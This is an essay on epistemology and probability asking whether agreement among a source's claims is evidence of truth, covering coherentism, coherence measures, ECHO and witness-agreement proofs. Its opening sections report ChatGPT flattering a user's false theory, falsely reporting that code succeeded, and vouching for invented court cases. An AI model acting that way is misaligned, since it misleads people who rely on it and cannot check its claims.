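# Whether the Coherence of a Source's Claims Is Evidence of Their Truth

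## What it means to judge a source by its coherence

A set of claims is coherent, in the everyday sense, when none contradicts another and some give reason to believe the rest. People use coherence as a test of truth when they have no better one. A detective compares two statements by the same suspect, and someone using a chatbot asks a question twice to see whether the answer changes. Philosophers who study knowledge and reasons for belief, a field called epistemology, have long asked whether a claim that passes such a test is more likely to be true. Since the mid-1990s this has also been a problem in probability theory, where parts of it have exact answers. A source, here, is whatever makes the claims, such as a witness, a document, an expert or an AI system. A report is one claim that one source makes on one occasion.

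For three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, relied on a source he could not check. His question to ChatGPT about pi had grown into a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers emerge over time, and which ChatGPT said could break the encryption that protects payments. Brooks had not finished high school and could not judge the mathematics, so he asked ChatGPT whether it was real. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation that drew on his full chat history, counts more than 50 such requests, and every answer reassured him. Futurism reports that when he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy". When he asked near the end whether it might all be a hallucination, ChatGPT answered, "The work is sound."

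The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper and found that they mixed up technical terms with informal uses of the same words. The code meant to crack the encryption had made little progress, but ChatGPT had reported a success anyway.

Fifty agreeing answers are strong evidence for a theory only if the same system would rarely have given the same answers about a worthless one. Brooks had no way of finding out how often it would have done so.

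### Three comparisons open to a hearer

Brooks compared the source with itself by asking again. This takes almost no effort, and it can expose an error even to someone who knows nothing about the subject, because if two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five models 270 questions about computer security and privacy, ten times each. Depending on the model, between 89.6% and 97.4% of the questions got consistent answers. One question was whether HTTPS, the protocol that secures a connection to a website, makes a site safe. Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. A user would have to see both answers to know that something was wrong.

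Agreement has no such automatic consequence, since ten identical answers may all repeat one mistake. In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, a court decision it had supplied for his brief, was real, and whether the other cases it had supplied were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, by the federal judge in the matter (Castel, 2023), shows that all of this was false. (Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of why he had asked, and the judge found that he had acted in bad faith.) The invented *Varghese* opinion cited further decisions, several of which were also invented. Opposing counsel and the court exposed the fiction by an external check, which is a comparison with something the source neither produced nor influenced. They searched for the cases and could not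 find them. Schwartz himself had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide since then that involve AI-fabricated material.

A hearer can also compare one source with another, but a second source adds little if it has absorbed the first one's output. Brooks escaped his delusion by describing the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. The newspaper then gave two other chatbots, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, excerpts from Brooks's earlier conversation with ChatGPT and let them continue it. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. The Gemini that helped Brooks had received the whole fantastical story at once, in a first message, rather than being led into it step by step.

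A hearer can also compare a source's claims with what they already believe, and Brooks did this too. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) recounts how he asked ChatGPT how a man without a high school diploma could be making mathematical discoveries. ChatGPT treated his background as a point in favour, replying that it was probably good that it was someone like him, because he had "a unique perspective". When the experts he wrote to did not respond, ChatGPT attributed their silence to the seriousness of his findings. These explanations left the story with no apparent inconsistencies but did not make it any truer.

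Many users check a claim further only when it doesn't fit their own beliefs. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) verified answers only when they "seem wrong or unclear to me", a policy that misses every error that sounds right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well people's own sense of plausibility protects them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. Some had an adviser that argued for the right answer in its early conversations, while others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned the difference, and followed the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one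 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate adviser persuaded people 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. The questions were hard (an earlier group had scored 47%, about what guessing would give), so better-informed people might well have done better, though people who cannot check a claim are usually not well informed about it.

### Coherentism and the regress of reasons

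A person's beliefs as a whole raise the same problem on a larger scale. When people explain why they believe something, they usually cite another belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, which the philosopher Erik Olsson revised in September 2025, uses the example of Lucy, who believes she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are that she has done well before and has prepared. Those beliefs need reasons too, and so do the reasons for them. This creates the regress problem, in which the chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, go on for ever, or return to a belief already in it.

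Foundationalists hold that the chain of justification stops at basic beliefs, whose justification does not depend on other beliefs. Descartes wanted these to be self-evident, but very little of what people reasonably believe meets that standard. Milder foundationalists require only that experience give some beliefs some support, which later evidence may overturn. Critics have found this obscure. Donald Davidson complained that nobody had explained how an experience, which is not a belief, could justify one.

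Coherentists deny that justification needs a foundation and hold that a belief is justified by its fit with other beliefs. This view would fail if it were only a defence of arguing in a circle. One of the decisions that ChatGPT invented for Schwartz, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent, and a longer loop through several invented cases would have been no better. Laurence BonJour, whose *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is the best-known modern defence of coherentism, replied that the regress argument wrongly treats justification as passing down a line from one belief to the next. He took justification to be holistic, meaning that it belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by being part of that system. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, sets out the account in four steps: the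 belief stands in inferential relations to other particular beliefs; the system they all belong to is coherent; the system is therefore justified; and so the belief, as a member of it, is justified.

This answers the regress argument as stated, since no line of reasons ever gets going. It has costs of its own. A belief may sit in a highly coherent system and be the one member that does not fit, so membership alone seems too little. And some critics, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* records, think the circle has merely moved, because what makes the system coherent is still that its members hold one another up. The usual images are friendlier. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) compares beliefs to the poles of a tepee, each of which helps to keep the others standing. (The poles of a tepee also rest on the ground, which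 is more or less what the critics go on to ask about.)

Coherentism in this sense is a theory of when a belief is justified. The coherence theory of truth is a much bolder doctrine, on which a proposition is true just because it coheres with some set of propositions. Few philosophers now hold it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the standard objection with the proposition "I am a coffee cup", which coheres very well with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces". Modern coherentists mostly take truth to be correspondence with the facts, or leave the notion unanalysed. Coherence would indicate truth by definition if truth were coherence, but if truth depends on how the world is, a coherentist has to explain why beliefs that fit together should also tend to fit the world.

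### Isolation and alternative systems

Two objections concern that point. According to the isolation objection, coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be fully coherent yet cut off from everything the beliefs are about. A Harvard course handout, *Lecture 17* (2025), illustrates this with "Magic Feldman", who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. If Johnson's beliefs cohere perfectly, so do Magic Feldman's, and a pure coherentist must count them all as justified, although nothing Magic Feldman sees or hears supports them.

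According to the alternative systems objection, for any coherent system there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. They cannot both be true. Yet if coherence is enough for justification, each is justified for whoever believes it, and coherence provides no basis for choosing between them. The standard reply, according to *Lecture 17*, is to accept that two people with very different beliefs may each be justified from their own point of view. This is a fair account of whether a person is being reasonable, but it doesn't help a hearer decide which of two coherent stories is true.

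BonJour added an Observation Requirement, which Hauptli (2013) quotes and criticises in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Under this requirement, a system that contains knowledge of the world must count as reliable some beliefs that occur to a person without inference, as perceptual beliefs do. Rival systems must also meet the requirement and stay coherent over the long run as such beliefs keep arriving. BonJour thought that few rivals, if any, would survive, and it is fair to ask whether anyone could build and maintain one. But the requirement concerns the system's beliefs about itself. BonJour himself wrote that it guarantees "at least apparent input from the world", and Magic Feldman could have apparent input, along with the belief that his spontaneous beliefs are usually right. Susan Haack had argued that coherentism gives experience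 no role in justification, and she later noted that BonJour had conceded the point.

Most coherence theorists have made some special provision for beliefs close to experience, and they tend towards weak foundationalism. On this view, some beliefs or reports have a little credibility of their own, perhaps very little, and coherence can amplify this credibility but cannot create it. C. I. Lewis held a view of this kind in 1946, which he modelled on unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story.

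Olsson ends his 2025 revision by writing that coherentists have struggled to get beyond the metaphor of a web, and that a fair number of the exact results that followed Lewis's work have gone against them. Some of those results support weak foundationalism. Others, which prove that no formula for coherence tracks truth in general, appear to damage even weak foundationalism. Some philosophers disagree, including Ted Poston, who argues that the trouble comes from the probabilistic framework and need not affect a theory built on explanation. Still, coherentism remains a minority view, except about moral beliefs.

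### Prior probability and the likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives "a little credibility" and "amplify" a definite meaning. The prior probability of a claim is how probable it is before the hearer takes a given report into account. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The two combine most simply when the hearer states the prior as odds, the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false:

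odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a source reports that it is true. The source would make this report 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

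How much a second, agreeing report adds depends on where it comes from. If it comes from another source with the same record, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, the hearer multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%, which is an example of amplification. If the hearer instead asks the first source again, and that source always sticks to its answer, it will repeat its report whether the claim is true or false. The second report's likelihood ratio, given the first, is then 1, and the probability stays at 31%. The same arithmetic illustrates the weak foundationalist's point, because multiplying the likelihood ratios of separate reports gives 1 if each ratio is 1, no matter how many reports there are or how well they agree.

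If a source readily approves false claims, its approval can't be strong evidence that a claim is true, even if we don't know how often it approves true ones. The likelihood ratio is the probability that it approves a true claim divided by the probability that it approves a false one, and the first probability can't exceed 100%. Suppose a chatbot reassures 95 of every 100 people who bring it a worthless theory. Even if it reassures everyone with a good theory, the ratio is only 100/95, or about 1.05. Someone who gave a theory a 10% chance of being good should then raise that to about 10.5%.

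## Consistency, probabilistic coherence and explanatory coherence

How often a false story passes a coherence test depends on how the test defines "coherent", and definitions have varied. In 1934 the philosopher A. C. Ewing complained that without a definition the coherence theory came down to "the mere uttering of a word". Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, repeat his complaint and borrow two examples from BonJour. One set of claims is "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black". The other is "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday". Neither set contains a contradiction, but only the first set's claims belong together.

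BonJour gave five criteria for coherence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. The minimum requirement is logical consistency. A system of beliefs gains coherence from probabilistic consistency (roughly, from not containing both a belief and the belief that it is very improbable) and from the number and strength of the inferential connections among its beliefs. It loses coherence if it splits into parts that have little to do with one another, or if it contains anomalies that it cannot explain.

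These criteria can conflict, as when one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, and BonJour hardly discussed how to weigh them. Counting connections also favours large systems, because more beliefs leave room for more connections. The encyclopedia suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs, but this only partly helps, because the number of possible pairs per belief still grows with the size of the system. Ten beliefs form 45 pairs, or 4.5 per belief, while a hundred form 4,950, or 49.5 per belief. Taking the properties separately makes it easier to see what coherence can establish, because a set of claims can have one and lack another.

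### Logical consistency and the preface paradox

Claims are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Claims about unrelated matters are almost always consistent, but they do not support one another. For example, someone who learns that today is Thursday learns nothing about the colour of a chair.

A contradiction proves that something in the set is false. But it is unreasonable to expect a source that makes many claims to get them all right. Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface to his 1952 book on the foundations of mathematics for the errors in the text, and the 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes how D. C. Makinson turned this apology into the preface paradox in 1965. Wilder had good reason to believe each statement in his book, and also to believe that at least one of them was false.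 These beliefs cannot all be true, yet it is hard to say which he should have given up.

A short, careless statement can have a better chance of being free of error than a long, careful one. Suppose a book makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the author should think the book probably contains an error. If it made 459 such claims, the author could be 99% sure of an error, as sure as they are of any single claim. By comparison, three independent claims with a probability of only 0.8 each are all true with probability 0.51.

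The paradox depends on the principle that someone who rationally believes two claims may also rationally believe their conjunction. Henry Kyburg had rejected this principle in 1961 because of cases like a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, where each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If it is rational to believe anything that is at least 99% probable, then it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also to believe that one will win. Kyburg concluded that a rational person may hold beliefs that cannot all be true, so long as no single belief is a contradiction. Many philosophers came to agree with him.

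This makes it harder to explain why anyone should resolve an inconsistency. One possible answer is that people can tolerate an inconsistency spread over a large body of beliefs but not one among three or four. The same seems true of sources. A contradiction between two sentences of an alibi is much more damaging than one somewhere in a 400-page memoir.

### Probabilistic coherence and the Dutch book

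The lottery player's beliefs cannot all be true, but the probabilities behind them are in perfect order. A source has probabilistic coherence if its probabilities obey the axioms of probability:

- No probability is below 0.
- A logical truth has probability 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

Probabilistic coherence requires that the probabilities someone assigns to a claim and its negation add up to 1. It concerns how sure someone is of various claims, and does not require the claims to support one another.

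The best-known argument for obeying the axioms goes back to Frank Ramsey and concerns bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple case, in which someone is 51% sure of a claim and 51% sure of its negation. If they treat these figures as fair prices for bets that return $1, they will pay 51 cents for each bet, or $1.02 in all. Exactly one of the bets will win, so they get $1 back and lose 2 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is a Dutch book. Whenever someone's betting prices break the axioms, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against them. Kemeny and Lehman each proved in 1955 that, given suitable limits on the bets, nobody can construct a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms.

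People with incoherent probabilities will not necessarily lose money. They can refuse to bet, and if the bookmaker took the opposite side of each bet, the same prices would guarantee them a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the axiom about logical truths is very demanding. Someone who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth may reasonably be 50% sure of it, but if it is one, the axiom requires certainty.

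Beliefs can obey the probability axioms perfectly and still be very wrong. Someone who is 90% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 10% sure that it is not, obeys the axioms. Someone who is 95% sure that Canberra is the capital, and 10% sure that it is not, violates them but is much closer to the truth.

The axioms also do not determine how the probability of one claim depends on the truth of another. If a hundred independent claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that they are all true is about 0.37. If the claims are instead that each ticket in a hundred-ticket lottery will lose, that probability is 0, because one ticket must win. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 0.99.

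### Mutual support and attempts to measure it

Ewing's definition of a coherent set required every claim to follow logically from the rest. Hardly any set of ordinary beliefs meets this standard. Even the claims about ravens fail, since one black raven does not prove that all ravens are black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which John was at the scene of a robbery, owns a gun of the type the robber used, and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows from the other two. C. I. Lewis required only that each claim be more probable if all the others are true, and the claims about John meet that requirement. A man who owns that type of gun and deposited a large sum the day after the robbery is more likely to be the robber, and so more likely to have been at the scene.

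Mutual support in Lewis's sense requires logical consistency, because if the claims could not all be true, the truth of all but one would rule out the remaining one. But it does not guarantee that the person who holds the claims is probabilistically coherent. Someone who finds the story about John compelling might think it more probable that he was at the scene and owned the gun than that he was at the scene. The probability axioms forbid this, because he was at the scene in every case in which both claims are true.

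Lewis's definition divides sets of claims into coherent and incoherent ones but doesn't give degrees of coherence. A coherence measure is a formula that calculates a degree using only the probabilities of the claims and their combinations. The simplest candidate is the probability that all the claims are true, but it can give partial agreement the same score as complete agreement. Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. If two witnesses both name John, the probability that both are right is 0.1. If one says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary", the probability is also 0.1, because only John's guilt would make both statements true.

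David Glass and Erik Olsson proposed measuring overlap instead:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This is the share of the probability covered by either claim that both claims cover. Tomoji Shogenji had proposed a different ratio in 1999:

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Shogenji's measure is the probability that both claims are true divided by what that probability would be if the claims were independent. It equals 1 for independent claims, exceeds 1 if they support each other, and falls below 1 if each makes the other less probable. For two witnesses who both name John, overlap is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and Shogenji's measure is 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1), or 10. If both say the culprit is one of the same three suspects, overlap is 0.3/0.3, which is still 1, but Shogenji's measure is 0.3/(0.3 × 0.3), or about 3.3.

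| What the two witnesses report | Overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The same one suspect | 1 | 10 |
| The same three suspects | 1 | 3.3 |
| The same five suspects | 1 | 2 |
| "John or James" and "John or Mary" | 0.33 | 2.5 |

Overlap is 1 in every case of complete agreement, while Shogenji's measure is higher when the agreement is more specific or involves more witnesses. A third witness who named John would raise Shogenji's measure from 10 to 100 and leave overlap at 1. Olsson suggested that overlap measures how far reports agree, while Shogenji's measure shows how striking their agreement is.

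That division is sensible, but the formulas can still rank the same pairs in opposite orders. The overlap measure ranks two witnesses who name the same five suspects as more coherent than a pair who say "John or James" and "John or Mary", while Shogenji's measure ranks them the other way round. Overlap can also be high without any mutual support. Two independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have an overlap of 0.82, although neither makes the other more probable.

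Branden Fitelson's 2003 measure averages how strongly the groups of claims within a set support one another. It reaches its maximum when all the claims are logically equivalent, so, like the overlap measure, it gives the highest score to witnesses who tell exactly the same story. Olsson objects that measures of this type need too many calculations and too many probabilities that nobody has. Philosophers have proposed many other measures without reaching a consensus. Schippers (2014), in *Probabilistic measures of coherence*, shows that no measure can satisfy even a small number of reasonable requirements at once. Bovens and Hartmann think that some pairs of sets cannot be ranked by coherence. A further question is whether any measure is truth-conducive, meaning that more coherent reports are always more likely to be true, other things being equal.

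### Explanatory coherence and Thagard's ECHO

Two claims can support each other even if neither explains the other. A fever makes a sore throat more likely, and a sore throat makes a fever more likely, because one infection often causes both. If a set of claims includes the infection as well as the two symptoms, it also contains an explanation of them. Explanatory coherence depends on how well claims explain one another and the evidence, and on how little they leave unexplained.

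The philosopher Paul Thagard developed the most detailed theory of it, along with a computer program called ECHO that applies the theory. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out seven principles, in which "incohere" means to resist holding together:

1. Symmetry. If one claim coheres with another, the other coheres equally with it.
2. Explanation. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these ties are.
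3. Analogy. Similar hypotheses that explain similar things cohere.
4. Data priority. Claims that describe the results of observation have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction. Claims that contradict each other incohere.
6. Competition. Two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they work together in some explanation.
7. Acceptability. How acceptable a claim is depends on its coherence with the rest, and a hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a few of the relevant observations and many of the others go unexplained.

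The competition principle makes explanatory coherence more demanding than logical consistency. In Thagard's example, a meteorite collision and a fall in sea level could both have contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs, so the two hypotheses do not contradict each other, but scientists generally treat them as rivals.

ECHO represents each claim as a unit in a network, with an activation between −1 and 1. Claims that cohere have a positive link, with a default weight of 0.04, and claims that incohere have a negative link, with a weight of −0.06. Every observation also has a positive link to a special evidence unit, whose activation always stays at 1. The other units typically start at 0. In each round, every unit receives a net input, which is the sum of its neighbours' activations multiplied by the weights of the links to them. If the net input is positive, the program applies this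 rule:

new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)

If the net input is negative, the program multiplies it by (old activation + 1) instead. The rounds continue until the activations stop changing, and a claim counts as accepted if its final activation is above 0.

Suppose that the police find a broken window and an empty jewel case. One hypothesis is that a burglar took the jewels, which explains both observations. Another is that the owner hid the jewels to claim the insurance, which explains the missing jewels but not the broken window. The two hypotheses contradict each other. In the first round only the observations gain activation, reaching 0.04 each. In the second round the burglar hypothesis gains 0.0032 from its two observations, and the owner hypothesis gains 0.0016 from its one. From then on each hypothesis lowers the other's activation, and the burglar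 hypothesis has the larger effect because its own activation is higher. The network settles with the broken window at about 0.55, the missing jewels at 0.52, the burglar hypothesis at 0.51 and the owner hypothesis at −0.17, which means that it accepts the burglar hypothesis and rejects the owner hypothesis.

A suspicious detective could add the hypothesis that the owner broke the window to mislead the police. The fraud theory would then explain both observations, but it would need two hypotheses to explain the window, so each link in that explanation would have half the usual weight. The burglar hypothesis would also compete with both parts of the theory. The burglar hypothesis then rises to about 0.60, while the hidden jewels end at −0.20 and the staged break-in at −0.37. This verdict is reasonable for most burglaries, but an owner who had staged one would have left the same evidence, and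 ECHO would still have accepted the burglar hypothesis.

ECHO also depends on its user, who must specify which propositions explain which. ECHO's advantage is that it doesn't need probabilities that nobody has. Thagard's network for the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy contains 143 propositions. He calculated that a standard probabilistic network built from the same input would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, and that ECHO's links could directly supply only 469 of them. However, ECHO's activations are not probabilities. Thagard chose the default weights because they tend to make networks settle quickly, so an activation of 0.51 does not mean that the burglar hypothesis has a 51% chance of being true.

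### Why data priority is not pure coherentism

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) describes the same task without a neural network. The claims are divided into accepted and rejected ones so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest possible total weight. A positive constraint links two coherent claims and is satisfied when both are accepted or both are rejected. A negative constraint links two incoherent claims and is satisfied when one is accepted and the other rejected. Checking every division soon becomes impossible, since 100 claims can be divided in more than 10<sup>30</sup> ways, so programs such as ECHO look for a good approximation. People may use a cruder method and consider claims one at a time, which can leave them with the weaker hypothesis because they met it first.

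In the original burglary case, accepting the broken window, the missing jewels and the burglar while rejecting the claim that the owner hid the jewels satisfies two positive constraints and the negative one. With ECHO's weights, this scores 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.14. Swapping the accepted and rejected claims produces a story in which the owner hid the jewels, but no jewels are missing and no window is broken. This story also scores 0.14, because rejecting two claims together satisfies a positive constraint just as well as accepting both. The same swap leaves the score unchanged in every network of this kind.

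This is a small case of the alternative systems objection, and data priority answers it. The link to the evidence unit favours accepting the observations, which breaks the tie. This preference comes from outside the relations between the claims, since Thagard justifies it by background knowledge that observations of certain kinds are very likely to be true. He does not treat observations as certain, and a network can reject one that fits badly with everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes the theory as a form of weak foundationalism.

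### What a failure of each kind can expose

A contradiction is the most definite sign of error, but it does not show which claim is false. A source that resolves it by dropping the true claim becomes more consistent and less accurate. If a source's probabilities violate the probability axioms, it has misjudged how confident to be about something, though everything it considers probable may still be true.

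A lack of mutual support is barely a failure, as the chair, the electrons and the day of the week illustrate. Claims that make one another less probable are more worrying. Suppose a suspect says that he had no money in March and that he bought a boat in March. Both statements could be true, but they need an explanation, such as a loan, and his story is incomplete if he doesn't offer one. A test of explanatory coherence is suited to finding such gaps, and to finding explanations that need a new assumption for every awkward fact.

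To notice a gap, however, the hearer has to know what would explain what, and a hearer who cannot check a source may get that knowledge from the source too. ChatGPT, for example, gave Allan Brooks a reason for the experts' silence. Explanatory coherence may also fail to settle whether to believe a single report. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, scores the case of one witness whose reliability is unknown. The hypothesis that the witness is truthful would explain the report, and so would the rival hypothesis that the witness is misleading. Accepting the report and one hypothesis while rejecting the other satisfies two constraints, whichever hypothesis is accepted, so the hypotheses tie.

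## How agreement between reports raises their probability

A second witness who tells the same story can change a hearer's mind even if neither witness deserves much trust alone. C. I. Lewis explains why with an example of unreliable witnesses, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The story might be improbable to begin with, and each report might confirm it only slightly. But false witnesses have a great many stories to choose from, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several witnesses chose the same one. Lewis compared this to drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row.

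Suppose that one of 100 equally likely suspects stole a painting. Each witness has a 1 in 12 chance of having seen the thief, and one who did not see the thief names a suspect at random. These witnesses are unreliable, but each is about ten times more likely to name Dora, one of the suspects, if she is guilty than if she is innocent. Each report that names her therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10. The prior probability of Dora's guilt is 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. One report that names her raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of 0.09. A second raises them to 100 to 99, or 0.50, and a third to 1,000 to 99, or 0.91.

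If the second and third witnesses only repeat what the first one told them, the probability stays at 0.09, as it would with fifty such witnesses. Lewis therefore insisted that the reports be independent. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) quotes his remark that without this requirement, unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement".

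### Whether agreement can create credibility

As a weak foundationalist, Lewis also required each report to have a little credibility of its own. BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. If BonJour was right, coherentists do not need to adopt weak foundationalism.

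One of Olsson's models shows why BonJour's idea is appealing. Suppose that two witnesses to the theft stood side by side, so that either both saw the thief or both are guessing, and the chance that they saw the thief is still 1 in 12. If both name Dora, the probability that they saw the thief rises to 0.90, because two guessers would rarely pick the same person. The probability that Dora is guilty also rises to 0.90. The agreement has made the witnesses credible, much as BonJour described. But it could do so only because the hearer already thought they might have seen the thief, which made each report some evidence on its own. If the hearer is certain that both are guessing, their agreement doesn't change the probability that Dora is guilty.

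Michael Huemer proved a general result of this kind in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out the steps. Let A be a claim that is neither certainly true nor certainly false, and let E1 and E2 be two reports that A is true. P(A | E1) means the probability of A given that the first witness has made the report. The proof makes two assumptions:

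- No individual credibility: P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A).
- Conditional independence: for someone who knows whether A is true, one report gives no information about whether the other witness will make theirs.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. By Bayes' theorem, P(A | E1) = P(A) × P(E1 | A) / P(E1). The report has no individual credibility, so the left side equals P(A), and therefore P(E1 | A) = P(E1).
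2. P(E1) is a weighted average of P(E1 | A) and P(E1 | not A). If one of two numbers equals their average, so does the other. The witness is therefore equally likely to make the report whether A is true or false. Call this probability k1, and call the corresponding probability for the second witness k2.
3. By conditional independence, the probability of getting both reports is k1 × k2 if A is true, and it is also k1 × k2 if A is false.
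4. The two reports together have a likelihood ratio of 1, so P(A | E1 and E2) = P(A).

The same steps work for twenty reports or a thousand. Poston illustrates the result with Tim and Tam, who each flip a coin and report that an event happened if the coin lands heads. Their agreement is no evidence that the event happened.

### Replies on BonJour's behalf

The result can still seem wrong. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects. Several witnesses independently name Smith, and the hearer has as much reason to think they are lying as to think they are telling the truth. It seems Smith probably did it, even though the witnesses had no credibility.

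Smith probably did do it, but those witnesses had plenty of credibility in the sense the proof uses. Suppose each witness is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who always names the culprit, or a liar, who always names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. The probability that a witness names Smith is 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/18 if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 9. One report raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. A report would be worthless only if the witness were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

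Roche thinks that BonJour meant something different by "no credibility", namely that a report leaves its claim no more likely to be true than false. On that reading BonJour was right, and Lewis could have agreed with him. Even witnesses who lie four times in five provide some evidence against Smith, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and if five of them independently name him the probability of his guilt is 87%. (If they always lie, a single report clears him.)

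Olsson objects that this gives each belief some credibility before any appeal to coherence, and BonJour's theory was supposed to work without such initial credibility. Roche replies that coherentists deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, so they can accept that someone's holding a belief makes it more probable. This reply may save coherentism as a theory of justification, but a hearer who is judging witnesses still needs each report to have a likelihood ratio above 1.

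Huemer came to think that his proof did not refute coherentism. In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), he derived a condition under which agreement between two sources without individual credibility can raise the probability of what they report. He developed the point in a 2011 paper, which he summarises in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* He had assumed conditional independence to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but a weaker assumption would also exclude them. The coherentist needs only that, once one witness has asserted A, the other is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false.

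Individually worthless reports can meet this condition. Duddy (2013) shows in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* that the impossibility results do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a driver ran a red light, and the car is equally likely to be any of ten colours. Each witness is equally likely to tell the truth about everything or to lie about the light and make up a colour. If one witness says that a green car ran the light, the probability stays at 50%, because a truth-teller and a liar are equally likely to say this. If two witnesses say it, they are either two truth-tellers or two liars who invented the same colour. The first explanation is ten times as probable, so the probability that the driver ran the light rises to 91%.

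This is a limited exception to what BonJour's critics claim. Each report on its own was no evidence about the light, but it was evidence about the colour, since one witness who says the car was green raises the probability that it was green from 10% to 55%. When the reports agreed, their credibility about the colour also gave some support to the claim about the light.

Huemer also found that his new condition had an odd consequence. Whenever two reports support a claim together but not individually, the absence of both supports it too. Suppose that each of two witnesses asserts A half the time, whether or not it is true, and that both assert it 40% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. With a prior of 50%, two assertions raise the probability of A to 80%. But the same figures imply that both witnesses stay silent 40% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if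 it is false, so their silence also raises the probability of A to 80%.

To avoid this, Huemer redefined a report without credibility as one that does not change the probability of A when the other witness does not agree. But such a report does make a difference to a hearer who does not yet know whether the other witness will agree. Agreement would make A more probable, and its absence would leave A as probable as before, so on average the first report raises the probability of A, which is all Lewis asked for. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible and claims only that probability theory alone does not refute it.

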